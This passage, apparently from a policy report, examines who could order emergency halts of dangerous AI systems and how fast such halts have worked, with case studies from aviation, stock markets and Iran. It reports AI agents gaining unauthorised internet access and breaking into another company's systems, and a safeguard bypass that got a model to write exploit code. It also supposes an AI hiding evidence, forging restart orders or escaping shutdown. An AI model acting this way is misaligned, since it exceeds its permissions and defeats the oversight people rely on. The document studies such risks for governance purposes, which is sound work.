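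People's responses to the early signs support Yudkowsky's argument. In June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue even after they had traced the alert to the agents, and nobody had to deceive them into doing so. Anthropic's threshold led to a public statement but not a halt. Yudkowsky's argument was always more about people than about machines, and it doesn't require the warning signs to be undetectable.

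People still disagree about how long AI will be able to do serious harm but unable to hide it. If that stage would have lasted two years, doubling the pace of progress would shorten it to one. Training could shorten it too, since every incident gives developers examples of misbehaviour to train against, and a model might learn from them either to behave better or to avoid getting caught. The known cases can't settle which is happening, because they include only the misbehaviour that people found. One of Anthropic's four cases went unnoticed for seven months even though the model didn't try to hide it.

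### Agreeing on the rule beforehand

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, examine how governments and companies could prepare for such an emergency. They distinguish between detecting a problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. They want developers and governments to agree in advance on what loss of control means, which warning signs count, and how to report them.

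Their distinction between detection and escalation fits July's events well. Someone at OpenAI saw the agents' behaviour in May, but most of the 55 days then passed without the information reaching anyone who understood its importance. OpenAI acknowledges that even in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Better monitors would have helped less than a rule specifying whom the first team should call and what it should stop. Laws requiring companies to report incidents can then help the information reach the government, if their deadlines are short enough.

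Governments could apply the principle behind OpenAI's half-hour rule, that staff stop when in doubt, to what they are able to see. They could require a developer to suspend its most capable models if it could not produce complete records of what those models had been doing, or if outside testers lost the access they had been promised. Either failure could be sufficient grounds, whatever the model's motives. This would also catch some cases in which an AI had hidden the evidence, since gaps in the record would be a reason to stop.

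Treating missing records as a warning sign would cause false alarms, because records also go missing for ordinary reasons. That is tolerable if the response is to suspend one company for a few days, but a worldwide pause is too drastic to order on that basis. The rule for ordering one would still need positive evidence from at least two independent sources, and somebody with the authority to judge it.

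## Who may order a halt, and how long the decision takes

A company can stop its own models whenever it chooses, but it has no authority over copies on anyone else's machines, and governments have little. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything. Only three of those apply to a system in operation, and none of the forty covers the servers, chips or power supply that the system depends on.

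Perez, a law professor, also used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded cases of AI harm. In about 80 per cent of them, nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was possible but something it required was missing, and in four fifths of those it was legal authority. By contrast, 30 of the 35 autonomous systems lacked the technical means. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, so they are a poor guide to an escaped AI, but they suggest that a new legal power to order a halt would achieve little without equipment that can carry it out.

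### From an alarm to an order

Suppose an AI company's monitoring software reports that a model is copying files to a server it has no reason to use. The staff on call first have to decide whether the alert is real. Under OpenAI's targets, they would be notified within half an hour and would rule out a false alarm within another half hour. The company could then stop the model in its own data centres without asking anyone. But it would be improvising, because Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model but not for halting one that is already running.

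If copies of the AI may have reached other companies' machines, managers and lawyers have to decide whether to tell the government. They may hesitate, because early evidence is usually ambiguous and a report could lead to an order against their product. The deadlines Perez lists give most of them plenty of time to delay.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report |
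| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency in the urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a public safety agency in the urgent cases |
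| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office or national regulators |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |

If OpenAI had treated its agents' unauthorised internet access on 26 May as a reportable incident, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the 15 days start only when a company recognises what it has found, and OpenAI's leaders didn't understand the agents' messages until much later. A report might not have led to a halt either. Perez points out that the California and New York laws don't specify what the agencies should do with a report, and don't authorise them to interrupt the model.

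The next table shows the estimated time an order against one American company would take if the AI Kill Switch Act were law. The clock starts when the alert reaches the company's on-call staff.

| Step | Rehearsed | Ordinary | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-call staff confirm the alert | 1 hour | 1 day | 3 days |
| Managers and lawyers report it | 2 hours | 2 days | 12 days |
| Government engineers check the evidence | 12 hours | 3 days | 10 days |
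| Officials consult other departments | 3 hours | 1 day | 5 days |
| Lawyers draft the order and the Secretary signs it | 2 hours | 1 day | 3 days |
| Total | 20 hours | 8 days | 33 days |

No government has run this procedure. A few entries are based on OpenAI's one-hour target and the bill's 15-day limit, and the rest are guesses. Still, the estimates show where time could be saved. In the slow case, a one-day reporting deadline would cut the total from 33 days to 19. In the rehearsed case, checking the evidence takes most of the time. Independent evaluators who already worked inside the company could do this faster, because they would know its systems and wouldn't have to wait for records. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, but Perez notes that the promise is voluntary.

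Even 20 hours might be too slow, because OpenAI's agents took over parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. Officials could save 12 hours by issuing a provisional order first and checking the evidence while the model was off, but the bill doesn't provide for that.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the largest AI companies to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts, and it would require the companies to keep the ability to do so.

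The bill covers a company only if it operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Read literally, the revenue test excludes every new model. A model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill could not cover it before January 2028, by which time its developer would probably have replaced it. The government could fix this without going back to Congress. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules on which companies and models to cover. The bill gives CISA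 90 days to write them and requires an update every year.

The Secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

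Only one of these requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the power could apply early, but the incident must already have happened. Strong evidence that a model was about to escape would not be enough unless the model had also hidden something or resisted control. The wording about intentions and goals could cause further delay, as Anthropic's six-week reassessment of its own incidents suggests.

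Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto the order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

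A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. The higher fine may be too low to deter the biggest companies. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is about $185 million a day, so it might lose less money by paying the fine than by withdrawing its main product. The bill also lets the department refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order. A company is much less likely to defy a judge than to risk a fine, but the court proceedings would take time.

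The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not have applied to it. Incidents count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event apparently would not trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and the break-in involved a model OpenAI had not released.

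The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so government lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached the open internet. OpenAI would reply that the agents were still taking part in a structured test, a term the bill doesn't define. The drafters may not have foreseen the problem, since the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident. Anthropic's four incidents also took place during hacking tests, so the exclusion would probably apply to them too. If Congress wants the power to cover such cases, it could limit the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

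The bill would also authorise much less than a compute pause. An order would require one company to act on its own system. A cloud company that resells a model might meet the tests too, but the Secretary would have to issue it a separate order, and a firm that only rents out chips would not be covered. The Secretary could not shut down a data centre on the chance that an unidentified AI was hiding there.

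H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### California and the other bills

California may act sooner than Congress. On 18 November, the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had requested in a September executive order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes three new powers the recommendations would give the state. It would set safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, using containment procedures that companies would have to prepare and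 get verified. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

Independent testing during training and development would cover models that a company uses internally or hasn't yet released. H.R. 9917 largely leaves these models out. The cap would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary work and decide how much human involvement was enough. A limit on the computing power that models may use for research would be easier to check against company records than a limit on how fast the research goes.

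None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. A California law could bind developers based there, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the state could not send inspectors into a data centre in Indiana or order a Chinese company to stop.

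Congress might also limit what California can do. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a broader law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), whose "critical safety incidents" include loss of control and the theft of model weights. As introduced, it would stop states from adding obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a summary Trahan issued on 19 November, a revised bill would let states keep stronger rules, but that bill has not appeared.

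Other proposals go further in some respects. Perez notes that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down training runs as well as finished models, and some operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown capability. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* describes a proposed ballot measure for a state commission that could issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm". Unlike the power in H.R. 9917, this one could be used before an incident occurs.

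### Powers governments already have

Existing American powers were created for other purposes. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. An export rule can cut off access, but it doesn't stop a developer's American staff from using a model inside the company.

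The president's general emergency powers are also a poor fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. A model trained in California and running in Virginia would be hard to describe as a foreign threat. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war, but it is unclear whether a data centre would count as such a facility. The government might use one of these laws anyway and let the courts decide afterwards, though its lawyers would probably lose time arguing over which to use.

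Executive Order 14,409, signed in June, doesn't settle who may order a halt. Perez finds that the order gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a leader, and that none of the five had a part in that month's export controls. The order's arrangement for government access to new models is voluntary.

A few other governments have more direct powers.

| Where | Who can act | What they can require | Main limit |
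| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Applies to the model's availability in the EU market |
| South Korea | Head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The recipient can refuse for good cause, and no agency is in charge |
| Vietnam | Responsible state agencies | Temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident | Reaches only systems under Vietnamese law |
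| China | Several regulators | Suspension of a generative AI service | Comes after a refusal to correct a problem, or in serious circumstances |

European rules require providers of high-risk AI systems to include a stop button, but only the organisation using the system, and not the government, can press it. A national regulator that finds such a system breaking the rules can order corrections, with a deadline of up to fifteen working days. That deadline is reasonable for a faulty recruitment tool but too slow to stop an AI that is copying itself.

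None of these powers is global. A European recall would not stop copies running in Virginia. An American order could have effects abroad if it made a developer stop serving a model everywhere, but it would not apply to foreign companies that held copies. Even if every government in the table used its powers on the same day, most of the world's AI chips could lawfully keep running, because the orders would apply only to particular models and services.

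### One body, several bodies or a shared rule

A worldwide pause could begin with an order from a single international body, an agreement among several bodies, or separate orders from national authorities that have accepted the same rule.

Letting a single body order a halt would be simplest for data centre operators, who would need to recognise only one signature. That body would also be an obvious target for pressure, and governments would demand vetoes before giving it such power. The UN Security Council, for example, can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can block a decision, including the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

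With several bodies, the wait depends heavily on how many must agree. If there are *n* bodies, each takes an average of *m* days to recognise a real danger, and their decision times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, then the average wait for *k* of them to agree is

*m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1)).

The table takes *m* as three days and assumes that each body has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a false alarm.

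| Bodies that must order the halt | Average wait in a real emergency | Chance that a false alarm causes a halt | Bodies needed to block a halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single body | 3 days | 10 per cent | One |
| Any one of three | 1 day | 27 per cent | Three |
| Any two of three | 2.5 days | 3 per cent | Two |
| All three | 5.5 days | 0.1 per cent | One |

Requiring any two of three bodies to agree is again a good compromise, with a slightly shorter wait than a single body and fewer than a third as many false halts. If ten governments all had to agree, the wait would average almost nine days. Real bodies would read the same evidence and talk to one another, which might speed up agreement but would also make a shared mistake more likely. Buterin's three signatures work like the second row of the table.

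A shared rule would let national authorities act without waiting for a joint decision. Aviation already works roughly this way. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European regulator followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March, all without a vote by a world body. But the regulators had let the aircraft fly for more than four months after the first crash. They also had a wreck to examine for evidence, and officials facing a suspected AI escape might have nothing comparable.

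Grounding an aircraft also protects a country's own passengers, whatever other countries do. A country that switches off its AI chips when others don't loses a lot and may get little protection from an AI running elsewhere. A shared rule would therefore need to oblige each government to act once, say, two others had confirmed the evidence. Each order would still come from an authority that local companies recognise, and local courts could review it. An international body could send the warnings and record who had complied, without the power to halt anything itself.

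A rule like this could start with a few countries. An American order alone would halt a large part of the world's compute, but enough would remain elsewhere to run a great many copies of a dangerous model.

### How much to decide in advance

Governments could let a halt begin automatically when a trigger is met, authorize a named official to order one, or discuss each case as it arises.

| | Automatic trigger | Authority delegated in advance | Case-by-case deliberation |
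| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes after detection | Hours | Days to months |
| Typical mistake | Halting over a faulty sensor or a harmless anomaly | One person misjudging the evidence | Acting too late |
| How someone could abuse it | By faking the trigger, or changing its definition | By pressuring or bribing the official | By delaying the decision |
| Best use | Suspending one model | A short halt at several companies | A pause of a year or two |

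Automatic triggers suit events that a computer can identify reliably, such as a model's weights leaving an approved network. Halting one model by mistake does little harm, because the company can restart it within hours. Using an automatic trigger for the world's data centres would be reckless, because anyone who learned to imitate the trigger could shut down a rival country's computing.

Delegation works only if a particular person has the job. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, although any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. If five officials shared responsibility for an AI emergency and none of them led, each could likewise wait for another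 to act. A duty officer with written criteria, a deputy, and legal protection for good-faith mistakes would have less reason to wait.

The duty officer could order a provisional halt of, say, three days, which would end unless a larger group voted to extend it. If 15 per cent of alarms were real, there would be between five and six false alarms for each real one. Halting for three days at each false alarm would stop computing for about 17 days in total, much less than a single mistaken pause of a year. But even one three-day halt might badly disrupt hospitals and payment systems, so the officer would need to exempt them or know that they had backups. A deadlock in the larger group would also end the halt, even if the alarm had been real.

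It makes more sense for officials to deliberate once the provisional halt is in place and the suspected AI has less hardware to use. They could then examine the evidence, hear from the companies and decide whether a long pause was justified. They should also be able to do this without the AI's help. Perez recommends that the supervising authority keep a plan that doesn't rely on the systems it may have to stop. He also wants operators to be able to verify orders by means the AI cannot control, since otherwise it could forge an order to restart.

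### Due process and concentrated power

Many people who accept that AI can be dangerous still object to giving officials the power to halt it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a halt, what would stop and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 at least partly answers these questions by naming the Secretary, the measures and the incidents, but it doesn't specify how long an order lasts or what a company must do to have it lifted.

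A company could lose most of its income in a halt before it gets a hearing. American law has long allowed this in emergencies, provided that a hearing follows. In 1908, in *North American Cold Storage v. City of Chicago*, the Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A model is easier to restore than destroyed poultry if the company keeps the weights, as H.R. 9917 would require, so a short halt is easier to justify. A halt of several months is harder to justify, because customers may leave for good.

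When Anthropic contested the June export controls, it accepted, according to Perez, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. It also argued that the government had shown no harm and that other public models could do much the same things. A statute could require officials to answer such arguments within days, but H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary reject a company's petition by not responding.

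A halt could also harm the company's customers, who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about how businesses would keep operating. H.R. 9917 directs CISA to consider slower or partial measures, a switch to backup systems, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Perez would go further and ensure that hospitals, banks and utilities can provide a minimum service without AI. That would protect their customers and make officials less afraid to order a halt.

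The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. A president could press the Homeland Security Secretary to close, or threaten to close, a company that had offended the White House. An openly political order would be risky because the bill would require the Secretary to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the decision in court. But a threat would leave no order for a court to review. The bill would also exempt the companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws, which would protect trade secrets but make it harder for the public to judge whether the danger was real.

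Perez proposes that every order state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short period unless officials show a fresh need, and specify the conditions for restarting. Affected companies would get a prompt review. Requiring officials from two agencies to sign would add some protection and perhaps an hour's delay, but the protection would be small if both officials answered to the same president. An independent commissioner with a fixed term would be harder to pressure, but also harder to remove if the commissioner ignored a real danger.

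Some opponents would rather leave the decision with companies, which understand their models best. But companies profit from keeping their models running, and they can't stop one another's models. Private control also concentrates power, because a few executives would decide how much risk everyone else had to bear.

A general compute pause faces a further legal problem because it would shut down many companies whose AI had caused no harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. Less than four weeks later, a federal judge blocked the suspension because the government hadn't justified applying it so broadly after one rig had failed. Officials needed another three weeks to issue a revised order. A court could block a compute pause for the same reason, and a misaligned AI that investigators hadn't yet found might then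 regain access to its hardware. Congress could reduce that risk by authorising a general pause in advance and specifying the evidence that would justify it.

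## How fast rehearsals and real shutdowns went

No government has ordered a compute pause, so the nearest evidence on speed comes from war games about runaway AI, an American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026, and halts in air traffic, share trading and national internet service. The useful figures in each case are the time from the warning to the order and the time from the order until it took effect.

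### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In the spring of 2025, RAND began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which simulates a meeting of the most senior US security officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 participants in the fourth session had served in government, but only one of the 12 in the third had.

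The game had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world, but nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set about a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

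Players in every session argued about who was behind the attack, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, which they could hardly ask for while mobilising against it.

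The players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Isolating data centres was the closest they came to a compute pause. But players in every session doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the kinds of machines under attack. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how much a shutdown would harm the public.

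By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Players in one session pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate any response.

RAND's designers wrote the week between the turns into the scenario, so it isn't a measurement. The length is plausible, though. After Hugging Face announced a real AI attack in July 2026, OpenAI took four days to discover that its own agents were responsible. The exercise also didn't offer players a working compute pause, so it can't show whether they would have used one in the first turn. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with better tools for tracing an attack. Giving some groups a working pause as well would show whether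 uncertainty about the culprit still delayed them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

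Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) use accounts from people on both sides to reconstruct how this led to export controls. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds the hour of the government's ultimatum, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the minute the order arrived. The two notices in the table come from *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) on the outage-tracking site IsDown.

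| Eastern time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about the bypass |
| Friday 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet to discuss it |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| About 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's directive reaches Anthropic |
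| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to cut off all users in all regions |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access |

The order came about a day after the warning, and the models went offline less than five hours later. Persuasion took up much of Friday afternoon. Amodei argued in three calls that the bypass was narrow and less dangerous than officials thought. Cai and Haslett report that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had proof. The 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30 pm, but the directive arrived nearly three hours later. A law that let officials issue a prepared order might have saved most of that time.

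The government may also have been considering the matter for longer than a day, with Amazon's warning only the last of several reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

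The models returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported at midday on 1 July that Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow. The public had been without Fable 5 for a little over 18 days, roughly 90 times as long as Anthropic took to withdraw it.

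The problem behind those 18 days was unusually simple. Amazon had described a specific technique, so Anthropic could train a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block it and measure how well that worked. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Investigators trying to explain why a model had escaped would have no such obvious test for deciding whether a restart was safe.

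The alarm may also have been false. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an incentive to find this, but outsiders had doubts too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. Officials decided quickly partly because they didn't wait for anyone to settle whether the alarm was justified.

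Anthropic and OpenAI didn't wait for the courts. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that it is unsettled whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a model hosted in America. Anthropic still complied at once, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, while saying publicly that the order was a mistake. Its models had been offline for 11 days when the first lawsuit came on 23 June. Perez notes that OpenAI also gave way that month, delaying the release of GPT 5.6 under protest at the government's request.

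A well-known American company can therefore withdraw a named model within hours, even when it disagrees with the order. A compute pause would require much more. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the directive didn't require anyone to switch off a chip. The company knew which cloud services offered the models and could ask them to stop. Officials were worried about what people might do with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and neither model had escaped or tried to stay online. The case gives a realistic time for the first response to a misbehaving model when its developer still controls every copy, but not for finding copies elsewhere.

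### Clearing American airspace in 2001

On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers had to act without knowing which aircraft were dangerous. Controllers in Boston knew of the first hijacking by 8:25 am, and the second aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 9:03. The 9/11 Commission recounts that a manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's national command centre then asked headquarters whether it wanted to stop all take-offs nationwide. Executives were still discussing this when the command centre gave the order itself at 9:25. At 9:42, the centre learned from the news that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon. Its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

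Sliney's order came 39 minutes after the second crash and 77 minutes after controllers knew of the first hijacking. About 4,500 aircraft were in the air. Dwyre (2021), in *Shutting Down the Sky*, an account from the US National Archives, says the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 pm, two hours and 34 minutes after the order. In the aviation press, AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) reports that the last airliner over the continental United States landed by 2:07 pm, nearly four and a half hours after the order.

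The same agency failed to make another urgent decision that morning. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighter aircraft to intercept the hijacked United 93. The command centre replied that people well above them had to decide. At 9:49, it raised the question with headquarters, where someone answered that "everybody just left the room". United 93 crashed at 10:03, and headquarters never asked the military for help with the flight. Sliney could land 4,500 aircraft because he gave the order himself, while the request for fighters needed approval from senior executives who were busy or hard to find.

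Nobody had trained for hijackings like these, and the 9/11 Commission calls the defence of the airspace improvised. But the steps in clearing the sky were ordinary, since controllers give pilots instructions all day and pilots expect to follow them. AIN (2007) reports that the FAA later acknowledged at least three earlier groundings, all for defence exercises. The order went out over the radio, by text message to cockpits and through the airlines' own networks.

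Another advantage of a broad order was that it worked even though some of the information was wrong. The military heard that American 11 was still flying towards Washington after it had crashed, and controllers suspected a Delta flight that nobody had hijacked. Landing every plane made those mistakes matter less. A compute pause would have the same advantage in a situation like the first turn of RAND's game.

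Aircraft are easier to stop than chips in one important way, because they run out of fuel within hours. Every flight had to land that day whatever the FAA did, and pilots wanted to land safely. A data centre can run for years, and its owner loses money by stopping. Flights resumed gradually after about two days, whereas a compute pause would last a year or more. Owners who would accept two days of losses might fight an order that long.

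### Automatic halts on stock exchanges

Since 1988, American stock exchanges have had rules for halting all share trading. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 per cent in a day. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent stops it for the rest of the day. The two shorter halts don't apply near the end of the trading day.

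The 7 per cent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. According to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the index passed the threshold on 16 March at 9:30:01 am, one second after the market opened, and reopening began at 9:45:01. The other three halts also lasted exactly 15 minutes. CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020) describes how a central data service sends a message and exchanges stop trading when they receive it. The exchanges had agreed to the rule years before, so the halts did not have to wait for a decision.

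The data services also test the system four times a year, and every exchange must take part in at least two of the tests. While preparing for one in 2019, the exchanges found they had different plans for reopening on the day after a full-day halt. They agreed on a common procedure the following March. A rehearsal of a compute pause might well reveal the same kind of problem, such as two cloud companies each waiting for the other to restart a service they both depend on.

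The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges, with advisers from big trading firms, so they were partly judging their own work. But the SEC, the federal stock market regulator, made the New York exchange's rule permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022).

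Share trading suits an automatic halt because the trigger is one public number. There is no such number for how close an AI is to escaping. An unnecessary trading halt also does much less harm than an unnecessary compute pause, since it delays investors by 15 minutes. Even so, the group opposed lowering the first threshold to 5 per cent, because triggers set too low had caused problems for the industry before. The exchanges' computers also keep running during a halt, so the rule is closer to a company suspending a model than to switching off a data centre.

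### Iran's internet shutdown in January 2026

On 8 January 2026, during mass protests, Iran's government cut the country off from the global internet. The first sign came at 11:50 UTC, according to *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* by Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic worldwide. Iranian networks stopped announcing 98.5 per cent of their address space under IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Overall traffic did not collapse until 16:30, when it fell by nearly 90 per cent in half an hour. It reached effectively zero at about 18:45.

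The main cut therefore took two and a quarter hours, or nearly seven hours from the first sign. Outsiders could measure the traffic but didn't know when officials gave the order, so the full delay may have been longer. The last tenth of the traffic took three and a half times as long to disappear as the first nine tenths. If computing power fell in the same way, officials might reach Buterin's 90 per cent cut quickly but take much longer to reach 99 per cent.

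Large network providers accounted for much of the fall, so the government had few companies to instruct. It had also shut down the internet in 2019, 2022 and 2025. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by Georgia Tech's monitoring project IODA, finds that the methods had become more sophisticated by 2026. But the 2026 shutdown appeared rushed. It took down Iran's domestic network and the SIM cards of approved users, both of which had kept working in 2025.

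Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) explains that the authorities left many technical routes into the country in place so they could let chosen people and organisations back online. A government running a compute pause would want to make similar exceptions for hospitals. It could also use such exceptions to favour its own agencies or friends, which is the danger Buterin hopes to avoid by making every chip stop together.

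Once a government has the means to shut down the internet, it can easily do so again, as Iran did. Some connections began to return later in January, but a second national shutdown started on 28 February as military strikes on the country escalated. Cloudflare measured traffic at well under 1 per cent of earlier levels. When service partly returned in May, Iranians had spent most of the year until then offline, according to Cloudflare (2026).

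Part of this speed came from coercion, since providers in Iran can't realistically refuse the government or delay it in court. Democratic governments shouldn't want that power, but they could still copy Iran's use of a few large providers as control points, and write the authority and the right of appeal into law beforehand. Iran's shutdown times also don't show how long it takes to power down a data centre, because cutting internet traffic leaves every computer running.

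### What the fast halts had in common

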